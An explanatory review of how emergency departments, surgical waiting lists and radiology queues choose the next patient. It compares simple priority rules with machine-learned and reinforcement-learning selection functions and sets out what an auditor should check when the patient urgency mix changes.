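# Auditing machine-learned patient selection in health-service queues when the mix of patient urgency changes

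## Triage queues and the simple rules that order them

Patient selection is the choice of which waiting patient a health service treats next when a doctor, an ambulance crew or an operating slot becomes free. Emergency departments face this choice every few minutes. Staff usually make it by judgement, guided by a simple rule such as most urgent first, longest waiting first, or a blend of the two. A computer can also make the choice, either by applying such a rule exactly or by using a function fitted to data. A fitted function can use far more information than a simple rule, but it can also fail in ways that are harder to foresee, particularly when arriving patients are, as a group, more or less urgent than those in the training data. An audit of such a function is a planned check against stated limits, with evidence that an outsider can reproduce. It needs a baseline for comparison, and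 the simple rules are the obvious candidates.

### From the door to the doctor

Acuity is how urgently a patient needs care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually judges it at triage, soon after the patient arrives, and records it as a category from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Five-level scales include the Emergency Severity Index in the United States and the Manchester Triage System in the United Kingdom and Germany. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, by Ding, Park and colleagues, studies four large departments around Vancouver that use the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS). The nurse there picks one of 474 coded complaints, each with a default triage level that the nurse can adjust to fit the patient's condition.

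Most triage scales sort patients and go no further. CTAS adds a target time for each category and a goal for how often a department should meet it:

| Category | Goal | Target time to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (resuscitation) | 98% | at once |
| 2 (emergent) | 95% | within 15 minutes |
| 3 (urgent) | 90% | within 30 minutes |
| 4 (less urgent) | 85% | within 1 hour |
| 5 (non-urgent) | 80% | within 2 hours |

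A category's target share is the share of its patients whom a doctor first sees within the target time. The CTAS guidelines describe the target times as ideals, not standards of care, and departments commonly miss them. In the Vancouver data, only 23 to 43 percent of category 2 patients got their turn within 15 minutes.

The steps before and after triage vary between hospitals. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department* (Furian, Walker and colleagues, 2022) simulates a department built from the most common parts of earlier published models, and its layout is a fair guide to the usual path. A patient registers with a clerk, sees the triage nurse and joins a queue for a first consultation with a doctor. About half then need tests, from 74 percent of category 2 patients down to 31 percent of category 5. These patients wait about half an hour for the results, then queue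 again for a second consultation with the same doctor. The others leave after the first consultation. Category 1 patients go straight to a resuscitation room and do not join the queue.

A doctor who becomes free in this department can choose among eight queues: new patients in categories 2 to 5, and that doctor's own returning patients in the same four categories. A selection function is a rule or model that takes the current state of the queue and returns the patient, or the queue, to serve next. Furian and colleagues' function chooses one of the eight queues based on the state of the department, and the patient at the head of that queue always goes first. This limits the harm a bad function can do, because it can hold back a whole category but cannot single out one patient within it.

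The acuity mix is the share of arriving patients in each triage category. In Furian and colleagues' department, 6.5 percent of patients are in category 2, 20 percent in category 3, 51.5 percent in category 4 and 22 percent in category 5. In the Vancouver departments, category 3 alone made up 43 to 51 percent of visits. A rule tuned to the simulated department would be applied to a rather different acuity mix in Vancouver.

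Other services face the same choice over different timescales. An ambulance dispatcher with one free crew and three open calls has to weigh urgency against how long each call has waited, and also consider distance. A surgical booking office with one free operating session chooses among patients who have waited months.

### Three benchmark rules

A benchmark rule is a simple, fully stated selection rule that we can compare with a learned function. The simplest is first come, first served, which selects the patient who arrived earliest, regardless of acuity.

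Fixed priority always serves the most urgent category with patients waiting, in order of arrival within it. When some patients return for a second consultation, the rule must also set whether new or returning patients come first. Furian and colleagues test four versions. In one, doctors see every new patient, down to category 5, before any returning patient. In another, they see every returning patient before any new one. In the other two, doctors work down the categories, and the versions differ only in whether new or returning patients come first within each.

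Accumulating priority lets waiting time and acuity trade against each other. Kleinrock (1964), in *A delay dependent queue discipline*, proposed a system in which each customer's priority starts at zero and grows linearly with time, at a rate that depends on the customer's group. The application he had in mind was the scheduling of computer jobs. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, took the idea up for health care. A patient in category j who arrived at time a has, at time t, the score

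score = bⱼ × (t − a)

where bⱼ is the weight for the category, larger for more urgent ones. The free doctor takes the patient with the highest score. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling them all leaves the order unchanged. Equal weights turn the rule into first come, first served, and very unequal ones bring it as close to fixed priority as one likes.

Kleinrock also showed that the manager of a stable queue can achieve any desired ratio between the groups' average waits by adjusting the weights, within the bounds set by fixed priority. Hospital targets concern the proportion of patients seen by a deadline rather than average waits, so Stanford and colleagues derived the full distribution of waits for a single-server queue. *A multi-class multi-server accumulating priority queue with application to health care* (Sharif, Stanford and colleagues, 2014) extended the result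 to several servers, but assumed that service times in every category follow the same exponential distribution.

Furian and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search that combines good candidates to produce better ones, to find the rule's weights that performed best over 10,000 simulated days. They scored performance on short total waits and few missed targets, with urgent patients counting for more. For first consultations, the search produced weights of 6.737, 2.438, 0.524 and 0.187 for categories 2 to 5.

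A category 5 patient who arrived 120 minutes ago has a score of 0.187 × 120, or 22.4. A category 4 patient goes ahead of that patient only after about 43 minutes in the department, because 22.4 / 0.524 is 42.8. A category 3 patient does so after about 9 minutes and a category 2 patient after about 3.

| Category | Weight | Minutes needed to pass a category 5 patient at 120 minutes | Target time (minutes) | Score at the target time |
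|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.737 | 3.3 | 15 | 101.1 |
| 3 | 2.438 | 9.2 | 30 | 73.1 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 42.8 | 60 | 31.4 |
| 5 | 0.187 | – | 120 | 22.4 |

These figures apply to a single moment. The category 5 patient's score keeps rising, so a category 4 patient who arrives at that moment needs 67 minutes to match it, if both are still waiting.

If the search had made each weight inversely proportional to the target time, every patient would reach the same score at their own deadline. The last column shows that the actual weights favour urgent patients much more strongly than that. A category 5 patient would have to wait nine hours to match the score that a category 2 patient has after 15 minutes.

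Returning patients fare even worse. The weight for a category 2 patient's second consultation is 0.041, so two hours after arrival that patient scores 4.9 and ranks behind a new category 5 patient who arrived 27 minutes ago. This happens because the targets count only the time to the first consultation. When Furian and colleagues set the search to minimise total waiting and ignore the targets, nearly two thirds of the weight moved to second consultations. Even a benchmark rule therefore depends on a choice of objective, and comparing it with a learned function is fair only if both were optimised for the same objective.

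### How much an ordering rule can achieve

Queueing theory gives exact answers for a simplified department with one doctor, where patients arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and nobody interrupts a consultation. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, derived the average wait under fixed priority for this case, and for several doctors if consultation times are exponentially distributed.

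For two groups, let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the share of the doctor's time that the urgent and the less urgent group take up. Each is the group's arrival rate multiplied by its average consultation length. Let R be the average time that a new arrival has to wait for the doctor to finish with the patient already in the room, counting zero if the doctor is idle. The average waits are

W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

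Virtamo's *Priority queues* derives the formulas in a few lines. An urgent patient waits for the consultation in progress, which takes R on average, and for the urgent patients already in line. The average number in line equals the arrival rate times the average wait (Little's law), so serving them takes ρ₁W₁. Hence W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁. A less urgent patient waits for R, for everyone in both groups already in line (ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂), and for the urgent patients who arrive in the meantime and go ahead (ρ₁W₂). Solving the two equations gives the formulas, which hold only while the doctor can keep up (ρ₁ + ρ₂ < 1). In *Priority Assignment*, Cobham (1955) withdrew an earlier claim that the result also covers permanent overload.

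Suppose one urgent and two less urgent patients arrive per hour, and consultation times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 minutes. Then ρ₁ is 0.25, ρ₂ is 0.5 and R is 11.25 minutes. Urgent patients wait an average of 15 minutes under fixed priority, and the others wait 60. Everyone waits an average of 45 minutes under first come, first served. Fixed priority therefore shortens the average wait by 30 minutes for urgent patients and lengthens it by 15 minutes for the others.

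That the gain and the loss cancel is no accident of the numbers. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that for Poisson arrivals the sum

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + …

is the same under every rule in a large class. In the example it is 33.75 under both rules. Accumulating priority with a weight ratio of four to one gives average waits of about 24 and 55 minutes, and again a sum of 33.75.

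Dijkstra (1982), in *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, lists three assumptions: no server stands idle while a customer waits, the order of service does not affect when customers arrive or how long their service takes, and nobody interrupts a service in progress. With one server, the proof swaps two consecutive patients. The patient moved back waits longer by the length of the other's consultation, and the patient moved forward waits less by the length of the consultation that used to come first. If each change in waiting is multiplied by that patient's own consultation length, the two products are equal and opposite, so the sum of waiting time multiplied by consultation length over all patients stays the same. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so it also leaves this sum unchanged. *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* extends the law to wider conditions than Kleinrock's.

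Under those assumptions, the law fixes the sum of the groups' waiting times, each weighted by the work the group brings, so a rule can only move waiting between groups. The plain average over patients can still fall. Virtamo points out that serving the quickest cases first minimises this average, which is why people at a photocopier let someone with a single page go first. If consultations are equally long on average in every group, the choice of rule affects neither the average wait nor the average number of people waiting.

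Real departments break the law's assumptions. They have more than one doctor, and Dijkstra gives a small example where this matters. Three customers arrive together at two servers, two needing one unit of service and the third needing two. The weighted sum is 1 if the long job starts at once and 2 if it has to wait. Patients also come back for second consultations, arrivals rise and fall over the day, and a long wait can make a patient sicker and the treatment longer. The law is therefore a guide to what to expect, not a proof about any particular hospital. It is still useful to an auditor, because if someone reports that a learned function shortens the wait in every category at once, one of the assumptions must have failed, and it is worth finding out which.

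Neither fixed nor accumulating priority adds capacity, so the choice between them determines who waits, and the differences grow as load rises. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) compares the two rules for a single server close to or beyond its capacity. For three groups of nearly equal size, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a doctor who is busy 99 percent of the time, the formulas it uses give average waits of about 55, 82 and 162 consultation lengths under accumulating priority. Under fixed priority, the waits are 1.5, 4.5 and 297. At 15 minutes a consultation, the most urgent group waits nearly 14 hours under accumulating priority and 22 minutes under fixed priority.

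No department settles into averages like these, because the rush ends or people give up and go home, but the direction is clear enough. Accumulating priority can get everyone seen in reasonable time when there is capacity to spare, but near saturation, constant weights spread the delay to patients who cannot safely wait. Oz and colleagues suggest raising the weights of the upper groups as load approaches capacity, so that only the lowest group's wait grows without bound. This protects urgent patients but causes starvation, in which some patients wait without any effective limit because others always go ahead of them.

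### How staff choose

Staff follow none of these rules exactly. Ding and colleagues examined more than 186,000 visits to the four Vancouver departments between April 2013 and November 2014. For each patient called in, they reconstructed who else was waiting at that moment. They analysed only categories 2 and 3, since category 1 patients often go in on arrival and categories 4 and 5 have a separate fast track. Staff departed from the order of arrival 39.7 percent of the time within category 2 and 52.8 percent of the time within category 3. When patients of both categories were waiting, staff took a category 3 patient 57.1 percent of the time. This last figure is high partly because category 3 patients outnumbered category 2 by more than two and a half to one, so several were often waiting at once, and some had waited a long time.

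Ding and colleagues modelled staff's choices by giving each waiting patient a value based on triage level, complaint and minutes waited, with higher values making a patient more likely to be seen next. A category 3 patient with a long wait could pass a category 2 patient with a short one, much as under accumulating priority. But in the best-fitting model, a patient's value rose steeply with waiting time at first and then almost levelled off. Depending on the department, this bend came between 8.5 and 18.4 minutes for category 2, which had a 15-minute target, and between 18.4 and 19.5 minutes for category 3, which had a 30-minute target. In one department, each extra minute multiplied a category 2 patient's odds of being seen next by 1.345 before the bend and by 1.001 after it. More than three quarters of the observations lay beyond the bend.

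Ding and colleagues suspect that the targets themselves cause the flattening, because once a patient has missed the deadline, seeing that patient sooner does nothing for the department's published figures. This is plausible, but all four departments used the same scale, and the explanation cannot be tested without data from a department that had no targets. *Accumulating priority queues versus pure priority queues for managing patients* (2019) reports simulations of an emergency department in which accumulating priority did better than pure fixed-priority rules. The paper also includes a variant with a similar flattening, in which a patient's score stops growing at the target time. This variant showed no advantage over the ordinary version.

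Li, Sun and Hong (2021), in *Who Is Next*, studied a large hospital in Calgary, where patients who need a ward bed often occupy an emergency bed until one comes free. There too, patients were more likely to go next if they were more urgent or had waited longer. When enough beds were blocked, staff also began to favour patients who would probably go home after treatment over patients of the same triage level who would need admission. In a simulation, rules modelled on this behaviour shortened the average wait for both groups. This does not contradict the conservation law, which assumes that the order of service does not change how much the department can do. Here the order does change it, because treating a patient who then goes home frees the bed for someone else.

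Fixed priority is easy to state and is a sensible benchmark for the safety of urgent patients. But these findings show that staff in these hospitals did not follow it, so an auditor who uses it as the only benchmark is not comparing the learned function with how staff chose patients.

### Waiting lists for surgery

Elective surgery has used explicit scores for longer, and some of them are accumulating priority systems, though they are not called that. *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery* (Valente, Testi and colleagues, 2009) describes a system at the San Martino hospital in Genoa. A surgeon places each patient in one of five urgency groups, with maximum waits of 8, 30, 60, 180 and 360 days. The score is the number of days waited multiplied by 360 divided by the group's maximum wait, which gives coefficients of 45, 12, 6, 2 and 1. Every patient therefore has the same score, 360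 points, on the day they reach their maximum wait. The emergency department weights lacked this property. Staff see the score as a percentage of the permitted wait.

One surgical unit planned all its admissions this way from August 2005 to March 2007. The share of patients treated within their limit improved towards the end of that period. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the score caused, because the ethics committee refused a controlled study on legal grounds and the hospital had no comparable earlier records. Surgeons still assigned the urgency group by judgement, and they met every three months to make their gradings consistent, which may have helped by itself.

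In Australia surgeons assign patients to one of three categories, with recommended maximum waits of 30, 90 and 365 days. Powers, McGree and colleagues (2023), in *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, report that some surgeons grade patients as more urgent than they are for fear that those in a low category will be left waiting. They propose a score that multiplies urgency by days waited. Urgency is measured with a short clinical form for each of ten procedures, and the items on the forms are weighted using clinicians' choices between pairs of hypothetical patients. In a simulation based on about 850 patients from one public hospital, the average wait fell from 364 to 331 days in the least urgent category but rose from 25 to 28 days in the most urgent. More worryingly, three quarters of the most urgent patients had their operation within 28 days under the existing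 system, compared with 33 days under the score, which meant that more than a quarter of them waited longer than the recommended 30 days.

Other scoring systems add up points for clinical factors but not for waiting time. Powers and colleagues object that a patient with a low score may then wait indefinitely, or not be offered surgery until their condition gets worse.

A more radical proposal is to stop prioritising. Sæther, Heggestad and colleagues (2019), in *Long Waiting Times for Elective Hospital Care*, simulated the ear, nose and throat department of Haukeland University Hospital in Bergen, Norway, using its actual 2015 referrals. They started with an empty waiting list and set capacity equal to demand. The average wait settled at about 10 days when each patient took the first free appointment, but reached 67 days when the department prioritised. Acute patients were seen on the first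 day under both policies.

The factor of seven does not refute the conservation law, because the law assumes that no server stands idle while someone waits, and this department's way of prioritising leaves servers idle by design. The department gives low-priority patients dates well into the future to keep nearer dates open for urgent patients who may come later. The simulated booking office began its search for a free slot 30, 90 or 113 days ahead, depending on the patient's group, even if the next morning was empty. Many slots went unused in the first months, and over the year the department used 82 percent of its capacity, against 97 percent without prioritising. The delay comes from booking ahead, so a rule that picks the next patient from those already present, as all three benchmark rules do, does not cause it.

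Sæther and colleagues' other simulations support this reading. Starting from the department's actual list of some 2,800 patients in January 2015, the average wait was 75 days with or without prioritising, because there was always someone to fill a slot. When they added 10 percent to capacity for the last three quarters of the year, the prioritising department used only 60 percent of the addition. They accept that a booking office could nearly eliminate the lost capacity by filling gaps at short notice. They also warn against dropping priorities while the list is long, since a uniform wait of 75 days would be too long for the more urgent of the non-acute patients. They advise shortening the list first with a temporary increase in capacity. At the time of writing, nobody had tested that transition, although some departments at Haukeland planned to try it.

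## How a selection function is learned from data

Fixed priority has no parameters to tune, and accumulating priority has one weight for each group of patients. A learned selection function can have many thousands of parameters, which a training procedure sets from past or simulated examples. The label "AI prioritisation" covers these functions and some simpler systems. A risk model estimates how likely a patient is to have a serious condition, and a separate rule converts the estimate into a place in the queue. A delay-cost model assigns the place directly, and its training penalises each mistake according to the harm caused by the resulting wait. A whole-state policy selects the next patient using information about everyone waiting, the staff on duty and the time of day. An auditor needs to know which of these a hospital has bought because they fail in different ways.

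### Risk models and delay-cost models

For a simulation study described in DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases*, Stanford University researchers trained a risk model on nearly 314,000 emergency visits between August 2020 and August 2024. When a doctor orders a CT scan, the model predicts how likely the scan is to show something that calls for action, and scans with a higher predicted likelihood move up the queue.

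The rule that turns predictions into a queue order can be crude. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) analyses radiology departments that use several programs, each designed to detect one disease. In one arrangement, a scan flagged by any program goes to the front, which amounts to fixed priority with two groups. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) simulates a finer rule. Its program is designed to detect eight findings, which two experienced radiologists ranked by urgency, and scans queue in that order. The order depends only on whether a finding is present, so slight and severe cases of the same condition rank equally. A missed finding would send an urgent scan to the back, so the simulation also moves any scan that has waited beyond a set limit to the front.

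These designs suit an auditor in one respect, because the prediction and the ordering rule can be checked separately. But reducing the prediction to a single diagnosis before ordering the queue can put a patient in the wrong place, even when the prediction is accurate. Suppose a scan has a 40 percent chance of showing a collapsed lung, for which each minute of delay does 100 units of harm, and a 60 percent chance of being normal, for which it does 1. The most likely diagnosis is "normal", so a system that diagnoses first puts the scan in the routine queue. Yet the expected harm from delay is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1, or 40.6 units a minute, which should put the scan ahead of one that certainly shows pneumonia, for which the figure is 20.

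In *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, summarised in Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026), Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem study a delay-cost model that assigns images directly to queues, without diagnosing first. In their mathematical analysis, diagnosing first does equally well only if the diagnosis is always right. They then took 112,120 chest X-rays, asked clinicians to rank the urgency of 13 lung conditions, and trained the image classifier MobileNet using both methods to sort the scans into four queues, from critical to routine. In a simulated radiology department, the direct method cut the total cost of waiting by more than 30 percent.

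*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier works in a queue. The predicted class determines a job's place in the queue, but the true class determines how long the job takes, so a misclassification also delays the jobs behind it. Two classifiers with the same error rate can therefore produce quite different waits.

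The 30 percent fall is in a total weighted by the clinicians' ranking. Gurvich says that the most urgent cases waited less. If the conservation law holds in that simulation, some less urgent scans must have waited longer. The fall doesn't show whether patients end up better off. In a randomised trial of using AI to prioritise chest X-rays, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect on the lung cancer diagnostic pathway (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

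### Solving simulated days with hindsight

Such risk models and delay-cost models score each patient separately. They do not account for whether three other patients are about to miss their targets, or whether five are about to return to the same doctor with test results. Furian and colleagues built a function that does, and believed this was the first use of machine learning to select patients for consultation. Their 2022 simulation study uses none of the more recent learning methods, but it describes every step in enough detail to examine.

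Furian and colleagues first generated 10,000 simulated days for training and another 10,000 for evaluation. On each day, four doctors, two triage nurses and a clerk were on duty around the clock, and arrivals peaked around noon. For each patient, the computer drew an arrival time, a triage category, the length of each consultation and whether tests were needed.

Once a day has been drawn, nothing about it is uncertain, and choosing patients becomes a scheduling puzzle. The puzzle needs a score, and the one they used most, called C-15, combines waiting with missed targets:

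score = Σ pⱼ × vⱼ × (Wⱼ + 15 × Sⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of patients in category j, vⱼ is the category's importance (3, 2, 1.5 and 1 for categories 2 to 5), Wⱼ is the average total wait in minutes, and Sⱼ is the category's shortfall from its target share, in percentage points. Lower scores are better. One point of shortfall counts as much as 15 minutes of waiting, and exceeding a target does not improve the score.

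A day's schedule is written as a list of queue names. If 20 category 4 patients arrive and 15 of them need a second consultation, the list contains "category 4, first consultation" 20 times and "category 4, second consultation" 15 times. The simulation turns this list into a schedule by running the day. Each time a doctor becomes free, the simulation finds the first entry whose queue has someone waiting for that doctor, sends in the patient at the head of that queue and deletes the entry. It never keeps a doctor idle on purpose, so no schedule can include holding a doctor back for an urgent patient who is about to arrive.

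The search for a good list uses simulated annealing, which makes small random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes things worse, so as not to get stuck. It starts from the best of the four fixed-priority rules and reshuffles short stretches of the list. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ / T)

where T, the temperature, starts at 2 and falls to 0.3 as the search proceeds. At the start, a change that costs one point has a 61 percent chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 0.3, the chance is under 4 percent. Ten searches run on each day, the best three continue, and then only the best one.

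Each moment in the finished schedules at which a doctor starts a consultation becomes a training example. It pairs a description of the department at that moment with the queue that the schedule chose. The description contains:

- the time of day, which doctor is free and how many doctors are idle
- for each category, how many patients have arrived so far and how many have missed their target
- for each first-consultation queue, its length, the waits of its first, median and last patients, the average wait, and how many patients will miss their target within 5, 10, 15 or more minutes
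- for each of the doctor's second-consultation queues, the same measures of waiting
- how many patients are registering, in triage or having tests, and how many of those having tests will return to this doctor

The selection function's inputs include a running count of arrivals by category, so a shift in the acuity mix changes them directly.

The learned function is a random forest of 200 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the description, fitted to a different random sample of the examples. The forest combines the trees' outputs into a probability for each of the eight queues, and the function picks the most probable non-empty queue. Because choices of category 4 dominate the examples, Furian and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer choices until all choices were equally common, separately for first and second consultations. Neural networks,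 logistic regression and support vector machines were about as accurate as the forest, and only single trees did worse, which suggests that the learning method mattered less than the examples and the description.

On days held back from training, the forest's choice matched the hindsight schedule 70 percent of the time. The rate was 78 percent when the forest chose from the queue of new category 4 patients, but only 47 percent when it chose from the queue of returning category 2 patients. Furian and colleagues point out that a choice can differ from the schedule and still be good.

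Learning from hindsight has a weakness. A schedule made in hindsight may start a long consultation because no urgent patient arrives in the next 20 minutes. A forest trained on such schedules does not have that information when it selects a patient. If most similar moments in its training data were followed by a quiet spell, it will also start the long consultation, even if the rare exceptions do enough harm to make the order of waiting patients matter a great deal. The most common choice in hindsight may therefore not be the best choice under uncertainty, and only a test on new days can show how much is lost by copying it.

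### What the function gained and who waited longer

That test compared the policies on the evaluation days. Each objective had its own forest and its own accumulating priority weights. The hindsight figures come from the training days.

| Policy | Combined objective (C-15) | Targets only | Waiting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-priority rule | 330.6 | 7.65 | 102.8 |
| Accumulating priority | 298.3 | 5.97 | 100.9 |
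| Learned function | 272.8 | 6.00 | 102.5 |
| Hindsight schedule | 243.4 | 4.89 | 102.4 |

The learned function scored 17.5 percent better on the combined objective than the best fixed-priority rule and 8.5 percent better than accumulating priority. It closed about two thirds of the gap between fixed priority and the hindsight benchmark, while accumulating priority closed a little over a third.

The advantage disappears when the objective is a single measure, either targets or waiting. Accumulating priority then did as well as the forest or slightly better. On waiting alone, it also beat the hindsight schedule, which should be impossible if that schedule is optimal. With 10,000 days in each set, this is unlikely to be luck. The annealing search, which Furian and colleagues had tuned for C-15, probably found little improvement on the fixed-priority rule it started from. A function trained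 to copy such schedules reproduces their faults, so an auditor should test the schedules as well as the function.

The gain on the combined objective came entirely from its waiting component. Based on the published target shares, missed targets contribute about 94 points to the score under both accumulating priority and the learned function. Under the learned function, 98.2 percent of category 2 patients and 87.4 percent of category 4 patients were seen in time, compared with 95.1 and 83.4 percent under accumulating priority. These improvements did not affect the score because both policies already met those two targets.

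Average total waits, in minutes, show where the difference lies:

| Category | One consultation, accumulating priority | One consultation, learned function | Two consultations, accumulating priority | Two consultations, learned function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 218.4 | 175.4 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 246.2 | 202.4 |
| 4 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 260.6 | 229.8 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 82.9 | 363.4 | 281.5 |

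Patients who needed two consultations waited 44 minutes less on average under the forest than under accumulating priority. Accumulating priority serves these patients badly because it gives second consultations very small weights. Because the weights are constant, it also can't move a returning patient forward specifically when no new patient is close to a deadline. The forest has the inputs to do that, and Furian and colleagues attribute its advantage to a better mix of new and returning patients.

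Category 5 patients who needed only one consultation had the largest increase in waiting time, with their average wait rising from 70.5 to 82.9 minutes. They make up about 15 percent of all patients in the simulation. Category 5 patients who needed tests waited 82 minutes less, so the average for category 5 as a whole improved, and an audit that broke down the results only by triage category would not show the increase. Some patients in categories 3 and 4 also waited slightly longer.

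All of this applies to days drawn from the same distributions as the training days. Furian and colleagues also tried other patient mixes, and accumulating priority performed best under one of them.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program makes choices in a simulation, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts towards choices that bring more reward in the long run. It needs no solved examples. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department Efficiency by Patient Scheduling Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a simulated department modelled on a hospital in Seoul. They took the treatment paths from the records of 11,357 visits. Based on interviews with an intern, they assumed a staff of three doctors, five nurses and one technician each for X-rays and CT scans.

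Whenever a member of staff becomes free, a neural network gives every waiting patient a value, Q, and the patient with the highest value goes next. Q estimates the total reward that will follow from the choice. After each choice, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(next state, next choice)

where r is the reward just received and γ is a discount factor, here 0.9999, so that distant consequences count almost as much as immediate ones. Early in training the program chooses patients at random, and it relies on its estimates more and more as they improve. The reward is minus the chosen patient's waiting time so far, with each minute counting 30 times for acuity level 1, 15 times for level 2 and once for the rest.

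Two features of this design matter to an auditor. First, the queue is described by proportions, such as the share of waiting patients at each acuity level, so a queue of five and a queue of 50 with the same make-up can be told apart only by the individual patients' waits. Second, the penalty for waiting is applied only when a patient is chosen, so the function incurs no penalty for a patient it never chooses.

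Lee and Lee compared the result with six simple rules. One multiplies waiting time by an acuity factor, so it is effectively an accumulating priority rule. The factors, calculated from the published constants, are 780, 330, 18, 14 and 10 for levels 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of patients at levels 1 and 2 whose stay exceeded their expected treatment time by more than one hour (level 1) or three hours (level 2).

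| Arrivals per hour | Accumulating rule | Fixed priority | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (normal) | 0.95 | 7.19 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 4.01 | 19.93 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 32.46 | 21.14 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 61.79 | 13.89 | 1.64 |

At the normal arrival rate, the accumulating rule was practically as good as the neural network, both on this measure and on weighted waiting time. The network did much better than the rule as arrivals rose, but this is weaker evidence for the network than it seems, because Lee and Lee kept the rule's constants the same at every load, and constant weights are known to serve urgent patients badly near saturation.

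Lee and Lee report that at the two highest arrival rates, patients at levels 1 and 2 waited about seven times as long under fixed priority as under the network. This is surprising because in a single queue, no rule that leaves consultations uninterrupted can give the most urgent group a shorter average wait than fixed priority does. They also report that fixed priority had the better weighted waiting time at those rates, which is hard to reconcile with the longer waits at levels 1 and 2, since that measure depends mostly on those waits. These results may have an explanation, since the department has several stages and the policies discharged different numbers of patients, but the paper does not give one. Someone would need to reproduce the high-load results before relying on them.

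### Newer policies for operating rooms and clinics

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty*, trained a policy for six operating rooms over a simulated ten-hour day. Each day begins with 55 planned operations, urgent cases arrive at random, and on about 39 percent of the test days a batch of five emergencies arrives together. The free rooms take turns choosing one of eight types of surgery, and the first patient waiting for that type goes in. A room can also stay idle, which Furian and colleagues' schedules do not allow. All rooms share one neural network. Training took about two hours on an ordinary Apple M2 chip, so computing cost would not stop a hospital from trying this.

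The day's reward is the sum, over patients who have surgery, of a fixed value for the operation minus a penalty that grows with the square of the delay. Overtime costs extra. On average over 500 test days, the learned policy earned the highest reward, though a simple rule came close:

| Policy | Reward, all days | Reward, emergency days | Urgent and emergency patients left untreated, emergency days |
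|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 772.6 | 814.3 | 1.02 |
| Planned cases first, longest first | 758.6 | 837.8 | 7.51 |
| Urgent and emergency cases first, longest first | 738.2 | 781.1 | 0.59 |
| Follow the morning's plan, fitting in urgent and emergency cases at once if a room is free | 669.3 | 776.9 | 0.43 |

On emergency days, the highest reward went to a rule that left an average of seven and a half urgent or emergency patients without surgery. The rule scores well because the reward, like Lee and Lee's, subtracts a penalty for delay only when a patient is treated. Under the published parameters, a minor urgent operation is worth 8 points, and the penalty is 0.004 times the square of the delay in six-minute slots. After 45 slots, or four and a half hours, the penalty exceeds 8. From then on, operating would reduce the total reward, while leaving the patient untreated would not.

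The learned policy did not exploit this gap on a large scale, but it left a larger number of urgent and emergency patients untreated than the rules that put them first. Liu and colleagues suggest adding service limits for such patients as constraints. An auditor can find this kind of fault without running the model, by checking what penalty the reward assigns when a patient is never treated.

A smaller study gives less reason to prefer a learned policy. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) simulated 365 days at a children's heart ultrasound clinic. Average waits were similar under the learned policy and four simple rules. When some sonographers were on leave, waits became relatively long under the learned policy and two of the rules.

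### Between simple rules and black boxes

Furian and colleagues call for research on the "middle ground" between accumulating priority and black-box models, meaning rules that staff can read but that use more than waiting time and a constant weight. They do not recommend that hospitals install their forest as it stands. Their results suggest starting with accumulating priority and adding one condition, such as how close the next new patient is to a deadline. If most of the gain comes from knowing when to take a returning patient, this rule might capture much of it, but they did not test it. They also note that accumulating priority, too, needs a computer system that tracks every patient and a simulation of the department to set its weights.

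Liu and colleagues propose distillation, which means fitting a small decision tree to the trained network's choices so that people can inspect it, and they mention audit as a reason to do this. The tree would only approximate the network, so if the hospital runs the network, an audit of the tree can miss the unusual choices that matter most. It would be safer to run the tree itself, even though it would perform somewhat worse.

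A readable rule can also come from a simplified model of the problem. Cheng, Argon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions*, do this for a neighbouring decision: how many ward beds an emergency department should request before doctors have decided whom to admit. At regular intervals, such as every hour, a prediction model estimates each patient's chance of admission and the time until the decision. One of their policies feeds the combined estimates into a formula based on the newsvendor problem, the classic question of how many newspapers to stock before demand is known. In its simplest form, with no charge for the request itself, the formula chooses the number of beds y for which

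probability(demand ≤ y) = c_b / (c_b + c_e)

where c_b is the cost of a patient left waiting for a bed and c_e is the cost of a bed left empty. If a waiting patient costs three times as much as an empty bed, the department should have enough beds to cover demand with a probability of three quarters. The version that Cheng and colleagues use adds a penalty on large requests.

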